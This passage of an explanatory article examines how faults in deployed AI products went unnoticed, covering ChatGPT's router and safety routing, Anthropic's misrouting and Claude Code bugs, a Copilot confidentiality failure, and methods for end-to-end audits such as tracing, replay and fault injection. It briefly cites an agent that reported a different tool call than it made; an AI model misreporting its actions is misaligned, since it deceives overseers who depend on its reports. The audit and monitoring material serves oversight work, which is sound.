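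OpenAI also used the router for safety. When a conversation showed signs of psychological distress, the router passed it to a model designed for such situations. OpenAI decided in advance which models should handle these conversations, so the router only had to detect them. The routers that Bhatti and Vaddina tested, by contrast, had to learn from past results which model would be safest.

Free users and Go subscribers lost both functions in December 2025, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. The December 11 release note quoted by Gizmodo mentions only the end of automatic switching for reasoning, but The Decoder reported that safety routing ended too. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said the users who lost the router preferred the standard chat experience.

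OpenAI justified the loss of the safety routing by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default model, now scored better on safety benchmarks. A careful default model does reduce the need for routing. But the loss affected users in distress, and a better general score doesn't show that GPT-5.2 Instant handles their conversations as well as the model that would otherwise have taken over.

By the release of GPT-5.1, some of the router's work had moved into the models. OpenAI said, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before responding, while a separate Auto mode still routed each query. A test of GPT-5.1 Instant therefore covers the model's decisions about when to think, but not Auto mode's decisions about when to use Instant.

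In 2026, OpenAI made the router less prominent. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* describes a new menu with up to three tiers (Instant, Thinking and Pro) and automatic switching as an option under "Configure". According to OpenAI, administrators of company accounts could send the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model called Thinking mini.

By late 2026, Instant no longer switched to a higher thinking level for complex requests on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety", but did not explain what triggered such a switch or which model took over. OpenAI removed the sentence about safety and the surrounding passage when it updated the page for GPT-6.2. The removal doesn't show that the switching stopped, and users have no obvious way to find out.

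ChatGPT still switches in other ways. Business accounts have a setting for automatic extra thinking, and when a user reaches a thinking limit, ChatGPT may continue with another available model. OpenAI says that since September 2026, ChatGPT Voice has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or work through harder questions.

### What a published safety score means

Safety scores usually describe a single model, but a product that routes between models can be safer or more dangerous than any of them. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 2 of 10 test prompts, with no prompt in common, so each has a published harm rate of 20%. A router that always picked the safe model would lower the product's rate to 0%, and one that picked the harmful model whenever they differed would raise it to 40%. The models' scores would be 20% in either case, so they can't be used to tell the two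 products apart.

A developer who can test every model could publish a worst-case failure rate by counting a prompt as a failure if any model in the pool fails on it. In the example, this rate is 40%, and no router could do worse on those prompts. The rate would also cover routing mistakes, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests, as long as each request reached a tested model in a tested configuration.

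The models' separate scores are enough only if users know which model answered, and ChatGPT's users often have trouble finding out. According to OpenAI, when Instant passed a request to Thinking in the GPT-5.5 version, ChatGPT did not always show the switch if the reasoning was brief. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to make the move to higher effort feel like the same model taking more time. This makes the product smoother but removes a clue that a different model may be answering.

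A name in the menu does not always identify the model behind it. OpenAI says the model behind "Instant" on company accounts can change as newer ones roll out. In October 2026, it noted that a default preset in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, gives some subscribers GPT-6.1 Terra and others GPT-6.1 Sol. *ChatGPT Models Explained*, a guide from the software vendor AI Toolbox, points out that for free accounts that month, OpenAI's help page named GPT-5.6 Luna while its release notes and pricing page listed GPT-6 Luna.

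An outside researcher who tests ChatGPT through the app measures whichever models the account got that day. The result includes the effect of any routing, which a test of one model would miss, but it may not hold for another subscription plan or a later week.

Safety routing can also make a system perform better on such a test than in everyday use. Test prompts about self-harm tend to state the problem openly, so a router that checks for signs of distress would probably send them to the more careful model. A person who hints at the same problem over a long conversation about something else might stay with the default model, which the test would not have measured.

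## How did such faults go unnoticed in deployed products?

A router can make a product worse even when it picks the right model. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's routing system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this error along with two unrelated bugs from the same weeks.

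### Requests that reached the wrong servers

Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens of context, and had set up separate servers for it. The router was supposed to send long requests to these servers and short ones to the ordinary servers. From August 5, it sent some short requests to the long-context servers, which answered them less well. The postmortem does not explain why. Unlike ChatGPT's router, this one did not choose between models, so users could not have spotted the problem by knowing which model had answered.

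At first, the error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share began to rise. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

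The router was also "sticky", meaning that it tended to send follow-up messages to the server that had handled the earlier request. Suppose that users send 20 messages each and that 0.8% of all messages go to the wrong servers either way. If the router chose a server independently for each message, about 15% of users would get at least one bad answer, usually only one. If it always kept the first server, only 0.8% of users would be affected, but all 20 of their answers would come from the wrong server. Anthropic's router fell somewhere in between, which helps explain why some users complained bitterly while others noticed nothing.

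Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

Before a release, Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Its engineers also made spot checks and tried changes on a small "canary" group first, but none of this caught the error. Anthropic said it missed the error because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The small share of misrouted requests must also have made the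 error harder to catch, since only about eight of 1,000 test questions sent through the router in early August would have reached the wrong servers.

Anthropic corrected the routing logic on September 4, 30 days after the error began. It finished deploying the fix to its own platform and Google Cloud by September 16, and to Amazon Bedrock by September 18. The company also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised better tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening their privacy. Most relevantly, it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, the only place the misrouting happened.

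The two other bugs affected how servers generated text, not where requests went. One, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, a compiler error, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. It involved an approximate top-k operation that picked tokens rather than passages. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an outside programmer, Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic tests of individual pieces of code) for the compiler error. Unit tests on the text generator would not have caught the routing error.

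All three bugs were active in late August and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. According to Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped engineers separate the bugs.

### Confidential emails in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers employees' questions using their work emails and documents. An organisation can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some emails protected this way. According to the Microsoft advisory quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled items from two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders do not seem to have been affected.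 A sent email often includes the messages it replies to, so TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot also had access to incoming emails in those threads.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows when the fault began. Office365ITPros says customers first reported it on January 21. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on a log of Microsoft's alerts, says it is unclear whether that was the date of the first reports or of an update that broke the policy. Either way, the fault had existed for at least 13 days when Microsoft issued its first alert on February 3.

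Within three hours of logging the problem, Microsoft had found the code issue and started to deploy a patch. The patch took much longer to reach every customer. On February 19 the company was still monitoring the rollout, which it expected to finish by its next update, due on February 24.

Few customers seem to have noticed the alert, which said only that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack suggests that this mild wording kept the fault out of the news until the website BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. A writer at Office365ITPros, a site for Microsoft 365 specialists, learned from a reader's comment that the fault had affected the site's account.

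An administrator who checked the settings during those weeks would have found the labels on the emails and the policy switched on. Office365ITPros argued that Microsoft should have caught the fault before release, because confidential emails routinely end up in Sent Items and the folder is easy to test. The site's author tested this after the patch by sending a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

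Microsoft said in a statement to The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, since the user had written the emails and they were in the user's own folders, and no published report contradicts it. England's National Health Service carried Microsoft's notice on its support site. According to TahawulTech, it told BBC News that the contents of any processed emails would stay with the people who had created them and that no patient information had been exposed.

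But the DLP policy was meant to keep confidential text out of Copilot even when the user had permission to read it. Microsoft conceded that Copilot had not worked as intended in this respect, but maintained that its "data protection policies remained intact". The policies' settings may have been intact, but Copilot did not apply them to two folders. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries within them.

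Microsoft blamed its own code, which rules out a mistake in customers' settings, but it did not identify the faulty component. The index might have lacked labels for those two folders, the search might have ignored the labels, or a later step might have passed the text to the model without checking them. The Project Bunny test is slight evidence for the last explanation. Copilot found the email in that test and withheld only its content, so the search seems able to return labelled emails in normal operation. In all three cases, the language model would have worked as intended by summarising the text it received.

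Microsoft deployed what it called a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide and began contacting some of those affected. TechInformed noted that public copies of the incident record left out when the defect was introduced, how many organisations it affected and how many emails Copilot processed. Office365ITPros called for a post-incident report covering whether the defect had always been there.

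### An index rebuild with no date and no owner

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a paper presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), opens with a fault in a RAG system. Rebuilding the index changed how the system normalised its embeddings, and after that 40% of the passages in its top results were irrelevant. The quality of its answers fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that compares answers with known correct ones. Nobody noticed for 11 days, because the search still returned passages, the model still wrote fluently, and each component passed its health checks for speed, errors and uptime.

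Normalising an embedding usually means scaling it to length 1. For example, suppose a query has the embedding (2, 1, 2), the passage on returns has (1, 2, 2), and a promotional passage has (6, 6, −3). The first two have length 3 and the third has length 9. With all lengths scaled to 1, the returns passage scores 0.89 and the promotional passage 0.44. Without scaling, an index that multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results gives the returns passage 8 and the promotional passage 12, so the wrong passage ranks first. The search still produces the usual number of results in the usual form.

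This explanation works only if the index assumes that every embedding has length 1 and so skips dividing by the lengths. True cosine similarity includes that division, so rescaling the embeddings cannot change it. Paul and Nandy write that the rebuild shifted the cosine similarities, but they don't explain how. They may have meant an index of this kind, or another kind of normalisation, such as subtracting an average from every embedding.

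It is doubtful whether the story describes a real deployment. Paul and Nandy say that the system ran in production, but they name no company, date or source. Their data consist of 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies, and they do not link the story to any of them. They repeat the story in their slides without identifying the system. They don't say in either version who noticed the fault, what the operator changed, or where the F1 scores came from. Calculating F1 requires a set of questions with known answers, and an operator who ran such a test every day would probably not have needed 11 days to see the drop. The story illustrates a plausible mechanism, but it can't count as evidence that the fault occurred.

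The same paper describes a similar case with better support, since Paul and Nandy present it as one of their company's incidents. A scheduled job re-embedded a collection with a newer OpenAI embedder, but the system kept embedding queries with the old one. Two embedders generally assign different meanings to the same directions, so the similarity between a query from one and a passage from the other is a poor measure of relevance. If both produce lists of numbers of the same length, the index can compare them without an error. The average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

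No outsider can check this case either, and at least one other incident in the paper cannot have happened quite as described. In that incident, a confidence threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and an equality test then failed. Both languages normally store those two values as the same number.

Paul and Nandy classed 51% of the 150 incidents as silent failures, in which the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every health check. These took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true average for silent failures is probably longer, because Paul and Nandy included only incidents that had a documented cause and had affected users or alerted an on-call engineer, which leaves out faults that nobody traced.

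### Reasoning that Claude Code kept losing

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in its context so that the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when the user returned. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug cleared reasoning again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. The agent had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

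Like a retriever, the program that cleared the context determined which text the model would see. The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on April 10, fifteen days after the release.

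Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Many users were angry by then. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The lost reasoning can't explain all of these complaints, because two other changes also made Claude Code worse that spring. From March 4 to April 7, Anthropic set a lower default amount of reasoning, and from April 16 to April 20 it used a prompt that told the model to keep its answers short.

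After the incident, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also gave its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. Opus 4.7, a newer model, found the bug when Anthropic tried it as a reviewer with that access, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### How the faults came to light

The delays in the table do not all measure the same thing, because the companies disclosed different dates.

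| Fault | Began | Known delay | Who noticed | Could a test of the model alone have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's router | August 5, 2025 | About 3 weeks to an investigation, 30 days to a fix | Users | Only on the long-context servers |
| Copilot and labelled emails | January 21, 2026, or earlier | At least 13 days to the first alert | Customers | No |
| Index rebuild (unverified) | Not stated | 11 days | Not stated | No |
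| Mismatched embedders (anonymous) | Not stated | 9 days | A user | No |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | 15 days to a fix | Users | No |

The Claude Code bug is the clearest example of a fault that testing the model would miss. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) had no problem, so a benchmark run through the API would have produced normal scores. Similarly, testing how well Copilot's model summarised emails would not have revealed that Copilot was giving it some emails it should never have received.

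The routing error is less clear-cut, because the answers got worse even though the model's name stayed the same. Sonnet 4 would have passed tests on an ordinary server. Testing it with short requests on a long-context server might have revealed the difference, but testers would have needed a reason to try that combination. A model's test results therefore apply only to the server configurations it was tested on.

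Testing the whole product is not enough to catch these faults. Claude Code's bug passed end-to-end tests because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and few automatic tests are likely to wait that long. Anthropic had promised continuous evaluations on live systems after the routing error, but half a year later its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. A test of Copilot would have caught its fault only if it included a labelled email in one of the two affected folders.

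Microsoft found the cause of the Copilot fault within hours of logging it, while Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the Claude Code bug. This is most likely because the Copilot fault was easy to reproduce. One labelled email in Sent Items could show that the policy had failed, because a correct system would never return the email's content. Anthropic's engineers had to work from complaints that answers seemed worse than usual, and the bug affected only some sessions.

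None of these accounts describes a fault that led to a dangerous answer. The faults at Anthropic made the product less capable, and the one at Microsoft broke a confidentiality rule. These incidents do not show whether such a fault has ever weakened a deployed model's refusals.

Users appear so often in the table partly because of how incidents become public. Companies seldom write postmortems about faults they catch before release, and they can't write one about a fault that nobody catches. The users in these cases were also well placed to notice. Programmers could see that their code no longer worked, and Copilot's customers could recognise their own confidential emails. But the customer with the broken headphones can't tell that the refusal left out the exception for defective goods, because they have never read the shop's rules.

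## What would an end-to-end audit have to record and test?

The customer with the broken headphones can't check the refusal, but an auditor who had the shop's rules and records could. If the refusal was wrong, the auditor would also need to find the cause, because several faults lead to the same refusal and each needs a different repair. The exception for defective goods may never have entered the index. It may have been in the index but not among the 100 candidates, the reranker may have dropped it, or the model may have received it and failed to apply it.

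### A record of one request

A trace records, in order, what each component received, chose and passed on. To tell these faults apart, the shop would need a trace that starts with the versions of the embedder, reranker, router, prompt and index. The index changes whenever someone adds a document, so its version number is useful only if the shop can restore that version.

The audit would next have to record the query exactly as the embedder received it. If the agent shortened the customer's message to "refund after six weeks", it removed the mention of the defect before the search began. The audit should also save the embedding, so that an auditor can recompute it later and compare the two. A mismatch would show that someone had changed the embedder, as in the case that went unnoticed for nine days.

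The trace must also record the identity and score of every candidate at both stages, including those just below each cutoff. If the exception ranked sixth and the reranker kept five, passing on one more passage would have been enough. If it ranked 4,000th in the index, the embedder is more likely to have caused the failure. Few products could practically save 4,000 candidates for every search, but an auditor can later run an exact search on a sample of queries to find any passage's rank.

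The trace must record which model the router chose and the scores of the models it rejected. It must also record the context exactly as the model received it, after any trimming. The Claude Code bug removed reasoning at this last step, so a record of only the earlier steps would have looked normal.

A chronological list of events does not show how they depend on each other. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that a late tool call may use something from many steps earlier, and that two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. Their software reconstructs these dependencies from matching file names, identifiers and values. An operator could avoid this guesswork by giving each passage and tool result an identifier and recording that identifier with every step that uses the item.

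An audit's reliability also depends on which program writes the record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported searching the region Montreal when its tool call had specified Ashburn. The paper proposes logging each call with a separate program that the agent cannot alter, then comparing that log with the agent's own report. The comparison can expose a false report about a call, but not a false account of the agent's reasons.

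### What tracing standards leave out

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, so that software from different companies can exchange it. Its conventions for generative AI include a record type for retrieval, which arrived in version 1.40, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The table compares what an auditor needs with the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and the fuller list in its *Gen AI*. "Opt-in" means that software leaves the field empty unless the operator turns it on.

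| An auditor needs | OpenTelemetry has a field for |
|---|---|
| Versions of components and index | Model names and the agent's version, but not the index's version |
| The query as embedded | The query's text (opt-in), but not its embedding |
| Candidates with scores | Identifiers and scores of the returned documents (opt-in) |
| Candidates just below the index's cut | Nothing |
| What the reranker received and kept | Nothing specific to rerankers |
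| The router's choice and alternatives | The model requested and the model that answered, but not the alternatives |
| The final context | Messages, instructions and tool definitions (all opt-in) |

With the default settings, the shop's trace would show that a search took place and perhaps how many results the agent asked for, but not which passages came back.

OpenInference, a set of conventions documented by the monitoring company Arize, covers reranking better. It has fields for a reranker's input and output documents, with scores, so an auditor can work out which ones the reranker dropped. It also has record types for retrievers, embeddings and guardrails, but Arize's list includes none for routers.

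Operators can add their own fields, so the shop could save the index version in either format. But an outside auditor would then have to learn a different format for each company. OpenTelemetry's format may also change. According to TrueFoundry (2026), an AI infrastructure vendor, the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release on August 21, 2026.

### Replaying a recorded request

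With a complete trace, an auditor can run a request again. Vispute and Kadam propose "mock replay", which gives a new model or prompt the tool results saved from an old run, so it can be tested on real cases without touching live systems. However, mock replay can't test the retriever, and it has no saved result to return if the new model writes a query that the old one never sent.

The auditor can instead restore the old index and run everything live. A single rerun proves little, because the model may choose differently the second time, as Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) measured how much runs of the same request vary. They collected more than 8,200 traces from two commercial assistants and a public question-answering pipeline, with the models' randomness set to zero and the random seed fixed.

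In system P, 92.4% of pairs of repeated runs differed somewhere, and 12.9% took different paths, for example by choosing another action. In system Q, 25.1% took different paths. The public pipeline's outputs also varied, but its path never changed because it always runs the same five steps. An auditor therefore has to run both the original and the altered version several times before attributing a difference to the alteration.

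Searches are easier to replay than whole conversations. In system P, the search results almost always changed when the rewritten query changed and almost never when it stayed the same. If the shop replays a saved query against a saved index and gets different passages, something in the search has probably changed.

### Swapping one component at a time

Suppose the shop wants to replace both its retriever and its model. It runs 1,000 refund questions with known answers through each of the four combinations. The table gives invented percentages of correct decisions.

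| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 80 | 84 |
| New retriever | 86 | 82 |

With the old model, the new retriever adds 6 points. With the old retriever, the new model adds 4. If the two gains were independent, the shop could expect 90% from making both changes, but it gets 82%. The interaction is the retriever's effect with the new model minus its effect with the old one:

(82 − 84) − (86 − 80) = −8 percentage points

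This could happen if the new retriever returned more superseded rules along with the current ones, and the new model gave the superseded rules more weight than the old model did. Each upgrade would have passed a separate test. With both upgrades, the result is still 2 points better than before, so the shop might never notice that either upgrade alone would work better.

Interactions take more data to measure than single effects because the errors of all four percentages add up. With 1,000 separate questions for each combination, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 4.6 points, so an interaction of 8 points would be distinguishable from zero. With 100 questions each, the margin is about 15 points. Using the same questions in all four combinations usually narrows the margin.

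Six components with two versions each make 64 combinations, and each additional component doubles that number. An auditor therefore has to choose which pairs to test. The best choices are probably components that exchange data directly with each other and that the organization is about to change at the same time.

### How far a change travels

Nilayam and Nayak offer one way to choose. For each link between components, they divide the size of the change in the later component's output by the size of the change in the earlier one's. They measure change differently for each type of output. For two sets of documents, it is the share of all the documents that appear in only one set.

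A link amplifies changes if its average ratio is above 1 and absorbs them if the ratio is below 1. The table shows some of the measured links.

| Pipeline | Link | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| P | Query rewriter to search | 1.13 |
| P | Search to answer writer | 0.31 |
| Q | Fast planning model to reranker | 9.02 |
| Q | Search to reranker | 4.09 |
| Q | Reranker to answer writer | 0.34 |
| Public | First query to second query | 3.23 |
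| Public | Second search to answer | 0.28 |

In all three pipelines, the wording of a query strongly affected what followed, but the final answer changed much less than the documents it was based on. Two links in system P amplified changes on average, even though more than half of the changes shrank there, because 12% to 23% grew by more than half and a few grew about sevenfold. In some of these cases, changing a single word in the query moved documents across the cutoff.

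Most of these ratios come from natural variation between runs, so a shared cause can make one component seem to influence another. To check, Nilayam and Nayak deliberately changed components in system P. Switching the query rewriter's prompt raised the share of runs that took a different path from 12.9% to 37.5%. Changing how the system classified the user's turn gave nearly the same share, 36.5%. An end-to-end count alone would not have shown that the first change acted through the search and the second directly on the planner.

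For system P, multiplying the ratios along a path predicted the combined effect well. The ratio was 0.857 from the user-message classifier to the planner and 1.069 from the planner to the answer writer. Their product is 0.916, and the measured ratio was 0.879. Nilayam and Nayak conclude that interactions were negligible in this pipeline. That is encouraging for anyone who can't test every combination, but they report the comparison for only two paths in one system. The ratios also measure the size of changes, not whether answers got better or worse.

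Replacing one of the shop's five passages with the exception for defective goods would barely alter the set of passages, but it should reverse the decision. An answer writer whose answers change little when the passages change may be sensibly ignoring noise or may be ignoring evidence, and the ratio is the same in both cases.

The same study gives a reason to distrust tests that run each component separately. Nilayam and Nayak compared what each component of system P produced with the expected outputs in its test set, on a scale where 0 means identical. The gap was 0.05 for the message classifier, 0.65 for the query rewriter and 0.70 for the answer writer. A test that feeds a component the expected outputs of the previous one therefore gives it much cleaner inputs than it gets in use. The gap for search was 0.90, but mostly because the search is designed to return many more documents than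 the reference set contains.

### Planting documents with known answers

An auditor who doesn't know what a search should have returned can create a test case with a known correct result. The shop could add a 17-day returns rule for a kettle it doesn't sell and ask about it every morning. The trace would show whether the rule reached the 100 candidates, the final five, the context and the answer. The question should be worded as a customer would ask it, because matching the rule's wording would make the test too easy.

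If 3% of the entries in the shop's index had become unreachable at random, 100 planted rules would have a 95% chance of including at least one unreachable entry (1 − 0.97^100). But entries can lose their links gradually as the index adds and deletes their neighbours, so newly planted rules would miss much of the damage. The shop would have to leave the planted rules in place for months and spread them over every subject and document type.

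Documents that should never be retrieved can also serve as tests. The labelled email about "Project Bunny" tested whether Copilot would disclose confidential text, and repeating that test daily in each mail folder could have caught the fault in Sent Items and Drafts. Hubs need a different check, such as a scan with HubScan, because they can displace other documents without displacing the planted ones.

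Planting documents is risky because a real customer might receive the kettle rule. The shop can filter planted documents out of customers' searches, but then the test searches run with different settings. It is safer to write the rule about a fictitious product that no customer would ask about, though the rule would still reach customers if it became a hub.

### Breaking components on purpose

In fault injection, the auditor breaks something in a copy of the system and checks whether an alarm goes off or a person notices. Paul and Nandy built a test system with a router, a retriever, a reranker, a language model, four tools and a program to coordinate them. They designed 23 faults, such as silently replacing the embedder or delaying a tool, and ran each one 100 times with and without each safeguard.

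One safeguard raised an alarm if the average similarity of the retrieved passages fell below 0.62. Another checked the final answer against those passages. Together they caught 73% of the faults that degraded answers without causing an error. The similarity check would have caught the mismatched embedders, whose average fell to 0.41, but it would have passed the shop's 30-day rule, which is very similar to the customer's question. The second check would have missed the problem too, because the refusal agreed with all the retrieved passages.

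The 73% is probably optimistic for other products, because Paul and Nandy designed both the faults and the safeguards and tested them on a single system outside real use. An operator can get a more relevant figure by injecting faults that have already happened. For example, it could send 0.8% of requests to a misconfigured server and count the days until someone reports the problem.

### Finding the step that went wrong

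Companies want software that can read a failed trace and name the faulty step. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested this on agents that answer a question through several searches. They corrupted the results of one search, so they knew where the fault was, then let the agent continue and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer.

They compared four methods:

- a rule that blames the first search whose results lack the words of the correct answer
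- a language model that reads the trace and names a step
- a repair test that reruns one search on clean documents, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether the answer becomes correct
- a repair test that also lets the agent redo all its later steps

When the fault was obvious, such as missing or irrelevant documents, the rule found it in 91% of cases at the first search and in none at the second or third. The rule picked the first search 96% of the time wherever the fault was, so the 91% is little evidence that it can locate faults. The language model and the first repair test found between 25% and 48% of the faults at the second and third searches.

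Pothuru and colleagues also tested a subtler fault, in which they changed one fact in an otherwise relevant document. The rule found none of the 51 faults introduced this way at the second search, while the language model found 49%, the first repair test 59% and the second 14%. The difference between 49% and 59% could easily be due to chance. All four methods were given the correct answer to the question, which an operator investigating a live failure often lacks, so these figures are more likely too high than too low for real use.

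Simple rules may do better in a narrow task. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) used fixed rules to label faulty tool calls in an agent that extracts data from product datasheets. The rules agreed with a human on 24 of 27 cases, or 89%. But 21 of the 27 had no fault, and the rules caught only three of the six faulty ones.

Real failures have no planted fault to check a diagnosis against. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collects 1,140 runs that failed naturally, with reference labels for the agent and step where each failure began. It focuses on long runs where a lot happens after the original mistake. Pothuru and colleagues' results suggest that these failures are the hardest to diagnose.

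For now, an automatic diagnosis is better for choosing which component to test than for assigning blame. If the diagnosis is that the shop's reranker failed, the auditor can put the exception back among the five passages, run the request several times and see whether the refusals stop.

### How many requests to check

If a fault affects a share p of requests independently, the chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, the sample needs

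n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At first, Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. For that rate, the formula gives 2.996/0.00803, or 373 requests. The table shows the results for the other rates Anthropic published.

| Where and when | Share misrouted | Requests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| Sonnet 4, early August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Amazon Bedrock, peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
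| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | more than 748,000 |

For small shares, dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same number.

The calculation fails when the same users keep getting the fault, as tended to happen with Anthropic's sticky router. If 0.8% of users got only bad answers and everyone else got none, a sample of 373 requests from 19 users would have a 14% chance of including a bad answer (1 − 0.992^19), because further requests from the same user add no information. If all 373 test questions came from one company account, the chance would be 0.8%. To restore the 95% chance, the auditor would have to sample one request from each of 373 users.

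Following users over time can also take less work. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message while the error lasted, so the complete histories of nine randomly chosen users would have had a 96% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.7^9). But the auditor would have had to read every message, and most would have been normal.

A reviewer may fail to recognise a faulty request that the sample includes. A sample of 373 requests contains three faulty ones on average. If the reviewer recognises only a quarter of faulty requests, 0.2% of all requests are both faulty and recognisable, and the sample has to grow to 1,497 for the same chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of normal requests, the original sample of 373 would produce about 18 false alarms and, on average, less than one correct flag.

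Misrouting is much easier to detect if the trace records which kind of server handled each request. Suppose ordinary servers give wrong answers to 5% of questions and wrongly configured ones to 15%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 1.2 million graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it. With the trace, the auditor can compare the two kinds of server directly, which takes about 140 graded answers from each.

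### Proving that a search ran correctly

A company that keeps its index with a cloud provider has to trust the provider to run each search properly. A dishonest provider could save money by stopping searches early and returning worse passages. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme called VIDA that lets the provider prove it followed the agreed procedure.

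The scheme improves on a simpler method, in which the data owner builds a graph index and calculates a hash for every entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry's embedding or links. The owner then hashes these fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. The owner signs this root hash and gives the index to the provider.

For each query, the provider returns the results, every entry the search visited, and the other hashes needed to recalculate the root. The person who sent the query checks the root against the owner's signature, then repeats the search on the entries received. The check succeeds if the results match and the search never needs an entry the provider left out.

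The proofs are very large. One proof, with embeddings of 3,072 numbers, was 77.6 megabytes, and the embeddings made up 93% of it. VIDA replaces the embeddings with short codes that commit the provider to particular values, and adds one combined proof that the similarity calculations used those values correctly. It also arranges the hashes so that entries a search tends to visit together share most of their proof. It was up to 6.6 times as fast as earlier methods and cut data transfer time by up to 99.2%.

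The signed root changes whenever an entry does, so an auditor could reliably link a result to a particular version of the index. The trace could use the root as the index version. But the proof shows only that the provider ran the agreed approximate search. If that search missed the exception for defective goods because no link leads to it, the proof would still be valid.

The scheme also assumes that the owner is honest. If the shop indexes a planted support ticket, the owner's software hashes and signs the ticket like any other entry, and every search that returns it comes with a valid proof. An owner who removed an embarrassing document before signing would also get valid proofs. Detecting either problem requires evidence of who wrote each entry and when someone added or removed it.

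Proofs and protected records are rare in practice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing agents and found little mention of traces that would reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tested the whole chain from evidence to action.

### Storage, privacy and delay

The amount of storage needed depends mostly on whether the shop saves the candidates' full text or only their identifiers. An embedding of 1,000 four-byte numbers takes 4 kilobytes, and identifiers and scores for 100 candidates take perhaps 2 more. At a million searches a day, that comes to about 6 gigabytes. Saving the full text of all 100 candidates, at 2 kilobytes each, would add 200 gigabytes a day.

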